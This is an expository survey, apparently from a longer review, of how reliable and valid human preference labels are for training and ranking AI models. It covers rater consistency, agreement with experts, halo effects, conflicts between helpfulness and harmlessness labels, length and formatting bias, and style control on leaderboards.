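Unstable scores don't prove that pairwise choices are unstable, since someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 80 may still know that it is better than a rude one. Direct evidence on repeated choices is scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like assistants to use remembered personal details. Ten participants returned after three days and compared the same pairs of answers to their own past questions, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. That gap is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The researchers decided to test their models only on the stronger preferences.

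A little algebra helps to interpret the 68%. Suppose a person picks their favoured answer with probability p each time, and the two occasions are independent. Ignoring ties, the chance of the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

If a rater independently picks the same response with probability p each time they see a pair, they will give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, which is a fairly strong preference. But raters with fixed views on 36% of pairs who tossed a coin for the rest would also repeat themselves 68% of the time, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Asking about each pair twice can't distinguish fairly strong preferences on every pair from fixed views on some and guesses on the rest.

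Raters seem more consistent when the question is descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. Allowing a one-point change is lenient on such a short scale, but the result suggests that raters change their answers to "which is better?" partly because that question is harder, and not only because they read carelessly.

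Wu also tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked why they had chosen it. They didn't object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised its accuracy.

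This experiment is better evidence about memory and explanation than about preference. The raters saw only one answer on the second page, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They could have chosen for a sound reason and then forgotten which text they chose. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't put much trust in raters' written explanations.

### Agreement between raters and experts

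Raters who were only guessing would agree with each other no more often than chance predicts. Real raters usually agree more often than that, but how much more varies widely. Wu's raters matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, compared with roughly 63% for Anthropic's own researchers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared one person's choice with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side called a tie. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers scored 900 answers for how well the answers supported human agency. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much higher in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people's ratings correlated at 0.967 on average.

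How ties are counted can greatly change the measured rate of agreement. People comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite sides in just 10% of cases. Most disagreements were between a preference and a tie.

The best evidence for the labels comes from comparing ordinary users with experts. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the voting site now called Arena, experts judged 160 comparisons that users had already voted on. *VisionArena* (2024) had PhD students check votes on conversations about images. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience relabelled 470 conversations about code and had to run the code before voting.

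| Votes checked | Users with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| *VisionArena*, with ties | 56% | 59% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

Except in the first row, users agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other. Some of this agreement is luck, since two people guessing between two options will match half the time. Researchers often allow for luck with the kappa statistic:

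κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for 50% chance agreement reduces the 80.4% for code to (0.804 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.61. The figure could not be that high if most votes were non-attitudes.

These results only partly support the labels. Chatbot Arena compared a strong model with much weaker ones, which must have made many of the choices easy. It attributed most of the gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts also mostly gave preferences, so they may have shared the users' tastes. Agreement between the two groups is closer to reliability than to convergent validity, for which Campbell and Fiske wanted agreement between very different methods.

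Agreement is lower for emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.33 between crowd workers and experts. The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and averaging more crowd ratings would not remove this shared error. Experts sometimes disagree with each other too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts' ratings of emotional support had a kappa of 0.80 for the quality "Soothe" but only 0.40 for "Endorse".

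### Scores and choices can disagree

People may also reach different verdicts depending on whether they score answers or choose between them. Bansal and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, choices between the same answers. The two methods gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons by people.

In most of the cases where the two methods disagreed, one produced a tie and the other a winner. Two decent answers can easily get the same score even if a person slightly prefers one. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of comparisons, which is about a third of those in which both picked a winner. Different people may have given the scores and the choices, in which case some of these reversals are ordinary disagreement between raters.

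A developer's decision to have people score answers or choose between them can change which assistant looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from an AI judge, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the results by choosing, selection with the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference assistant by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the score-trained model. When people evaluated by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one.

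Raters' choices seem to be steadier than their scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts judged the same paintings by choosing between them and by scoring them, and their choices agreed better than their scores on all four measures.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a similar contrast over time. They analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share who said both were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among individual voters, tracked by network address. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed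 flat.

People's standards rose while their ranking of the models stayed the same, so scores from different years may not be comparable, even for the same answer. The share that stayed flat is an average over many voters, and individuals may have changed their minds in ways that cancelled out. But these results suggest that the instability in PRISM's scores is a poor guide to how unstable pairwise labels are.

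### Preferences that depend on beliefs about the system

A rater's choice can also depend on what they think the system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive, all of them legal.

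After excluding people who failed quality checks, the researchers had 46 participants in each group, and they analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. Participants who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

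The raters may have been rational. They were told that their preferences would help to improve the car, and a clumsy driver should stay away from a cliff edge even if a skilled one would save time by driving along it. But two people with the same values could give opposite labels because they disagree about the car's abilities. Something similar could happen with chat assistants, though this experiment didn't test that. For instance, a rater might prefer a refusal because they doubt the assistant can give safe medical advice.

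### How unreliable labels hide real relationships

Random error makes labels look less valid than they are. Suppose a developer correlates labels with a criterion, such as an expert's check of whether the advice works. Errors in either measure pull the correlation towards zero. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the criterion)

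Suppose the labels have a reliability of 0.6, the expert's check has a reliability of 0.8, and the observed correlation is 0.35. Even a perfect relationship would then show up as a correlation of only about 0.69, the square root of 0.6 × 0.8. Dividing 0.35 by 0.69, which is called correction for attenuation, gives about 0.51. The shared variation, which is the square of the correlation, rises from about 12% to about 26%.

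The corrected figure depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the labels' reliability were 0.4, the corrected correlation would be 0.62. Ten returning raters are too few to settle which value is right. The formula also requires a correlation-like reliability coefficient, so a developer can't directly enter a percentage such as 68% repeat agreement. It assumes, too, that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the rater and the expert are both swayed by a confident tone, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

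A perfectly reliable label needs no correction, but it may still measure the wrong thing. For example, students may consistently give five stars to a charming driving instructor who teaches badly. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit, since a rater who always interprets the instructions in the same odd way will pass every consistency check they propose.

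## What a single preference score captures and leaves out

Even if a rater makes the same choice every time, a developer may not know which qualities decided it. Askell and colleagues wanted assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, but most preference datasets have one label for each pair of answers, so that label has to cover all three qualities. It can do so only if raters reject false and harmful answers. Some developers collect separate labels instead, which helps only if raters can tell the qualities apart.

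### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of what goes into an overall score. They gathered 900 texts that summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest.

One group of online workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, marking yes or no for each. A text could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, badly formatted, factually wrong, inconsistent with the request or inconsistent with itself. It could also refuse a reasonable request, or overstep what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They never saw the list of errors, so it could not influence their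 scores.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered scores. Refusal lowered them the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller effects. Four kinds of error, including harmfulness, had no estimated effect.

The result for harmfulness comes from the method. Lasso regression, which they used, is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. In its usual form it minimises

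½ × average squared error + α × sum of the absolute weights

Hosking and colleagues set the Lasso penalty α to 0.01. If an error occurs in a share p of the texts and is unrelated to the other errors, the penalty shrinks its weight by α / (p(1 − p)) points, stopping at zero. Workers marked only about 0.3% of the texts as harmful, two or three out of 900, so the shrinkage for harmfulness is about 3.6 points on a scale with only four points between worst and best. Even if being harmful lowered a text's score by three points, Lasso would have given harmfulness a weight of zero, so the experiment supports no conclusion about harmlessness. The shrinkage is about 0.5 points for refusals and 0.2 for factual errors, so refusal still had the largest weight despite the penalty.

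The low weight on factual errors is more informative, but it is probably an underestimate, because unreliable marks pull a regression weight towards zero, as they do a correlation. Agreement between workers was only 0.64 for factual errors, compared with 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The wording of the task matters too. The second group had to imagine that they had sent the request themselves and answer the question "how happy would you be with each of the responses?" That question is about approval, so the answers are unlikely to track accuracy closely.

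### The halo effect in answer ratings

Hosking and colleagues also included attention checks, in which one of the two texts on the screen answered a different request. For example, the request might be about descaling a kettle, while the text correctly explains how to prune roses. Such a text should fail on relevance, but the researchers explicitly instructed workers to pass correct information on factuality even if it was irrelevant. They also told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

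Workers gave the misplaced text, which had been written for a different request, the lower overall score over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also marked misplaced texts as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than texts the same model had written for the right request. The true error rates should have been about the same, so the difference measures the halo effect, in which one obvious flaw lowers the marks for unrelated qualities. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not change, perhaps because workers can see those at a glance and rely less on an overall impression.

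Some of the factual marks may have another explanation. A worker who sees a description of a two-litre kettle under a request about a camera might read it as a false claim about the camera. That would be a misreading of the instructions, and it explains the extra marks for self-contradiction much less well.

A halo effect can presumably also lead raters to overlook faults in an answer that impresses them. In a later experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that workers missed more errors in assertive answers.

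Training raters doesn't remove the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in school essay marking as the correlation that remains between sub-scores after a statistical model has allowed for essay quality and marker severity. Both trained human markers and AI judges showed it, with no credible evidence that the AI judges were worse. When Sunkavalli asked an AI judge for each sub-score in a separate request, the halo fell by half. A developer could try the same with people by having a different rater score each quality, though that multiplies the cost.

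### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the best-known dataset that separates helpfulness from harmlessness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reported that developers had trained more than 200 models on it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) counted over 500 public reward models by October 2026.

Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. They collected no separate labels for honesty. Raters in the helpfulness task chose the answer that was more helpful and honest, so the data can't show how much honesty affected their choices.

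The two sets of labels conflict sharply. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on one set alone and tested it on the other, it did far worse than guessing. This is likely because people labelling for helpfulness choose answers that carry out the task, so a model trained on their labels scores a plan for a bank robbery above a refusal. Larger models handled a mixture of both sets better. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may learn to distinguish the two kinds of request and score each accordingly.

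Below-chance accuracy shows that the two sets of labels favour different behaviour. It is weak evidence that raters can distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness, because they judged different conversations under different instructions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closer to testing this, since people ranked the same answers once for each quality. In its example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the fuller, better organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. A single label for that pair could record only one of those rankings.

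Even a dedicated harmlessness label can be too narrow to separate the best responses from adequate ones, a case of construct underrepresentation. Raters in Anthropic's harmlessness task picked the worse answer, so the data mostly show what to avoid. Bai and colleagues found that a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator" model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it, but their labels gave the model few examples of this behavior to learn from.

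Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. The helpfulness-trained models picked the better answer in 87% of easy pairs from a standard benchmark, but in only 23% of one set of trick pairs, where the worse answer only looks helpful. The harmlessness-trained models got 74% of those trick pairs right, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign of robustness to deceptive answers. But the same models got only 18% of the easy pairs right, so they may simply have scored eager, detailed answers lower whether or not the answers were good.

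On a test of factual accuracy, all three kinds of model scored between 27% and 33%, where guessing gives about 25%. The models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which contain little factual knowledge, so the low scores don't show that the labels failed to capture the honesty raters had supposedly rewarded.

### Five scores from the same rater

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2*, a dataset of 21,362 answers, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead had at least three people score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.791.

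| Attribute | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, which means they share 89% of their variation. Wang and colleagues think factual accuracy became more decisive because newer models nearly always write coherently. That would be a point in the labels' favor, but it seems to contradict the low weight that Hosking and colleagues found for factual errors.

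Much of the contradiction comes from the instructions given to raters. HelpSteer2 raters were told to treat helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". Correctness covered completeness as well as truth, and an answer that did not attempt the task scored 0. A refusal would therefore have counted as incorrect, whereas Hosking and colleagues counted refusals and factual errors separately. Because HelpSteer2's definitions of helpfulness and correctness overlap so much, a high correlation between the two was almost guaranteed.

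The same people also gave both scores, one after the other, and there is a rough way to check whether they carried an error from one to the other. If a single rater's score has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rater's scores have a reliability (ρ) of 0.79, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.92. By Spearman's formula, two scores with this reliability and unrelated errors cannot correlate above about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness are the same thing. The observed correlation between them is 0.943. The margin is small, and kappa only approximates a reliability coefficient, but the result suggests that the two scores share some of their errors. A halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences both scores, would produce shared errors. So would an honest mistake, because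 a rater who wrongly believes that an answer is false has good reason to lower both scores.

The 0.943 figure shows that raters seldom called an answer helpful while calling it incorrect or incomplete. They could have produced the same figure without checking the facts or being able to tell a true answer from a convincing false one.

The low figures in the table are more encouraging. If raters had scored everything on a general impression, verbosity would probably have risen or fallen with helpfulness, and it hardly did. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, though a halo effect is less likely to show up here because neither high nor low verbosity is clearly better. The coherence scores are hard to interpret because most answers scored near the top, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

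HelpSteer2 provides less information about harmlessness. Raters recorded safety only as pass or fail, and it is not one of the five scored attributes.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the same raters then chose between the two answers. Their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the choice captures distinctions that a five-point scale misses. But these raters had all scored helpfulness and correctness just before choosing, and a visitor to Arena who votes without scoring the answers first might choose differently.

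### Working backwards from choices to features

Few datasets come with separate scores, so researchers have developed ways to infer raters' reasons from their choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied one such method to seven datasets. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, re-expressed each difference using about four of 32 possible features. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. The features captured about two-thirds of the predictive signal available to a full reward model.

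The results differ greatly between datasets. On Arena, refusing the request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points, and so did expressing uncertainty or deflecting. A single Arena vote therefore reflects harmlessness to some extent, but often favors the more harmful answer. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss on other skills.

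Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers in every pair are equally harmless, the labels can't show whether raters care about harm. Hosking and colleagues had this problem because they had only two or three harmful texts.

The method largely misses honesty. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is true. The features are also only correlated with raters' preferences and may not explain them. In one dataset, answers that mentioned sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the requests. A reward model trained on that data could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

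*Inverse Constitutional AI* looks for a short list of written principles that a language model can use to reconstruct the labels. *From Weights to Words* (2026) asks raters for their reasons and condenses them into a few dimensions. This could reveal concerns that nobody thought to look for, but it depends on the raters' explanations being accurate, and Wu's raters readily explained choices they had not made.

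*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models before and after training on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo tagged each conversation for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score. After training, harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The labels evidently reflected harmlessness and not just fine writing. The trained model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also found these choices hard to predict. Without added features such as length and toxicity, none of ten language models reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

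### Did raters miss the errors or not mind them?

A defender of single scores can accept nearly all of this and still see no problem. A product description that gives the wrong weight is more useful than a refusal, because the user can correct it. Perhaps refusals should lower the score more than factual errors do, and the overall score reflects how much users care about each quality. NVIDIA's results give this view some support. A reward model trained on helpfulness scores alone did slightly better on a standard benchmark than one trained on all five attributes, at 93.0 against 92.4.

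The defence works only if raters knew about the errors. The average cost of an error can be written as

average penalty = chance of noticing × penalty once noticed

If a factual error lowers a response's average score by 0.2 points, every rater may have noticed it and taken off 0.2 points, or one in five may have noticed it and taken off a full point. In the second case, raters care a good deal about accuracy, but the average score doesn't reflect this because most of them missed the error.

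Hosking and colleagues found evidence that raters miss many factual errors. In their follow-up experiment, workers asked to look for errors marked 4.3% of ordinary answers as factually wrong. The researchers carefully checked about 60 such answers and marked 20.3%. The researchers weren't neutral judges and the sample was small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters who only give an overall score and aren't asked to check anything presumably notice even fewer errors.

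Another of their results is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The workers who looked for errors also gave overall scores, and these scores correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error than the other group's scores did. Looking for errors may have led these workers to give errors more weight. But a worker's general impression of a response could also have influenced both the errors they marked and the score they gave, and this halo effect could produce the same pattern.

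To test whether raters miss errors or don't mind them, researchers could show one group the answers alone and another group the same answers with each error pointed out and corrected. If the second group's scores are much lower, the first group had missed the errors. If the scores are about the same, raters don't mind the errors, at least for that kind of request. The errors would need to vary in seriousness, since a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong publication date. The raters should include people who will use the answers, because a paid annotator loses nothing when a product description is wrong.

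NVIDIA may already have the data for an easier check. HelpSteer2's raters had the option to record that they were unsure about correctness because they couldn't verify key information. If helpfulness and correctness ratings are as strongly correlated in those cases as in the rest, raters were probably inferring correctness from how good the answer seemed.

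## Preference for longer and more formatted answers

Raters who can't verify an answer can still see its length and formatting. Researchers can easily measure both, so they are good features to test when looking for what sways labels without making answers more helpful.

### Length as content and length as a cue

Suppose a cyclist asks how to take the pedals off a bike. A short answer says to turn each pedal anticlockwise with a spanner. A longer one adds that the left pedal has a reversed thread and comes off clockwise. Another long answer repeats the short one and adds a paragraph on the satisfaction of home repairs.

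A rater might prefer either long answer to the short one. The extra words in the first long answer include something the cyclist needs, so the label reflects helpfulness. A rater who prefers the second has taken length as a sign of quality, so the label reflects something other than helpfulness (construct-irrelevant variance). Length can also count against an answer, because reading takes time.

People tend to choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes users cast during ordinary chats. An answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in answers with how they rated them. Length was not among the qualities in the survey, but it had the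 strongest association with ratings, even after controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position on the screen. A one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings.

Longer answers are not always better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical prompts were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety.

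### Training on length alone

The most striking early evidence about length comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained small language models with ordinary RLHF, then repeated the training with a formula in place of the reward model:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length scored 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5, regardless of content. The researchers then compared each trained model with the model it started from, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

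| Dataset | Source of the labels | How often the longer answer was chosen | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after training on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated by a language model | 63.1% | 63% | 64% |

The formula did about as well as reward models trained on thousands of labels. Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the reward gain from ordinary RLHF remained when they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. In a version of the training that kept answers shorter, 15% of the gain remained.

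These results are weaker evidence about people than they seem, because AI judges decided every win and may favour longer answers. Only the WebGPT labels came from people hired to compare answers, and those people chose the longer answer just 55.7% of the time.

Length also can't be the whole reason the formula worked. On WebGPT, the model trained on length won almost as often as the model trained with ordinary RLHF, even though its answers averaged 118 tokens, roughly half the other model's 230. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training on length also made the answers more descriptive, because a penalty for moving too far from the starting model kept the model from reaching the target length with repetitive padding.

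Their most worrying result is that the WebGPT reward model may have learned little besides length. The researchers discarded WebGPT pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained a new reward model on the rest. Its accuracy was 52.6%, barely better than guessing, compared with 61.5% for the original. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, which is still well above chance, so that reward model had learned a good deal besides length. Both drops may be partly due to the smaller training sets.

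### How a leaderboard controls for style

If voters favour long answers, a wordy model can climb a leaderboard without being more useful. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a statistical correction called style control.

The first step is to measure style in every vote. For length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length:

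(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. It did the same calculation for the number of headers, lists and bold phrases, then put all four measures on a common scale.

The second step is to add these measures to the Bradley-Terry model. On a leaderboard the model estimates a strength, s, for each assistant instead of a reward for each answer. With length as the only style measure, the formula is

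P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

where z is the difference in length on the common scale and γ (gamma) is the weight that voters appear to give it. The last step is to find the strengths and the weight that together make the recorded votes most probable, and to rank the assistants by strength alone.

Suppose assistants A and B are compared in 1,000 votes. In 800 of them, A's answer is longer by one unit (z = 1), and A wins 520, or 65%. In the other 200, A's answer is shorter by one unit (z = −1), and A wins 90, or 45%. Overall, A wins 61% of the votes, and the ordinary model estimates A's lead in strength as ln(0.61 / 0.39), or about 0.45.

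With style control there are two equations to satisfy:

s_A − s_B + γ = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

s_A − s_B − γ = ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

Adding them and halving the result gives a lead of 0.21, which makes γ 0.41. The model predicts that A would win about 55% of votes if the two answers were always the same length. A third assistant that beat B in 58% of votes with answers no longer than B's would rank below A before the correction and above A afterwards.

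In the real data, LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length. If two assistants are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer has about a 56% chance of winning. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

### When the correction removes real quality

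Style control can't tell why the longer answers won. In the example, A may win more often with its long answers because they impress voters, or because they mention the reversed thread on the left pedal and its short answers don't. The votes would be identical, and so would the estimated weight, which is roughly

γ = c + a × k

where c is the effect of length itself, a is how much voters value useful information, and k is how much useful information comes with each extra unit of length. A fair correction would remove only c. Style control removes the whole of γ, and if three-quarters of it comes from information, about three-quarters of what A lost in the correction was deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

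Voters seem to want longer answers to some requests than to others. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web. The weight for length was 0.334 across all requests but only 0.156 for factual lookups, such as checking a date. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. People may want more detail on complicated matters, or they may use length as a shortcut when quality is hard to judge. They would have less need of that shortcut for a factual lookup, because they can easily see whether the answer contains the date they asked for.

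In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two explanations. They analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged AI answers to scientific questions. For each pair, software estimated how much of one answer's content was missing from the other. An answer with one standard deviation more unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win. With content and citations held constant, extra length made an answer 1.2 points less likely to win, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

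For these raters, the advantage of a longer answer seems to come from the content it adds. But the software measured only whether content was different, and different content can be false or irrelevant. Researchers judging questions in their own field may also be less easily impressed than the public.

### How rankings changed

Style control changed some assistants' ranks a lot. The table shows ranks before and after each leaderboard applied all its controls. Several assistants can share a rank when the votes don't separate them.

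| Leaderboard | Assistant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
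| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |

Many people suspected at the time that the two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, ranked too high, and their drop fits that suspicion. But the new order isn't evidence that the correction worked, because neither leaderboard includes an independent measure of quality to check it against.

Scale AI also controls for how long an answer takes to load, because its users favoured slower answers. The company suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1, in the version that reasons before answering, from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improves the answers, some of that drop is an over-correction too.

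Arena still uses style control. Its *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley-Terry model, which is easy to extend with additional features. The *Chatbot Arena* entry on a site that tracks AI benchmarks lists the style-controlled ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view.

The practice differs between leaderboards, however. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company switched its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default, having noticed that style affects search votes differently from chat votes. In May 2026 it added corrections for two more biases in votes collected during ongoing conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Neither bias depends on the answer's content, so correcting for them is much less risky than correcting for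 length.

### Formatting and tone

As with length, a preference for formatting may or may not reflect helpfulness. Numbered steps help a cyclist follow repair instructions on a phone while holding a spanner, but bold text scattered through a reply to a condolence message doesn't help the reader. Leaderboard data show that formatted answers win more often, but not whether the formatting made them more helpful.

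One case in Scale AI's data is close to a pure difference in presentation. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text where its rivals used headings and lists, and Scale AI showed users the output unchanged. When Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. The model's format may simply not have suited the chat window, which is weak evidence of how useful its answers were. But readers may really have found them harder to follow.

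Arena has tried extending style control to emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and controlling for tone lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. In those cases, controlling for tone would penalise the assistant for doing what the user asked.

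### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations should be a good test of whether voters look past appearances, because a reader can open the source and check it. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations won more often, with a weight of 0.209. They then used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the web page it cited. The number of supported claims had a weight of 0.29, and the number of claims with irrelevant citations had almost the same weight, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

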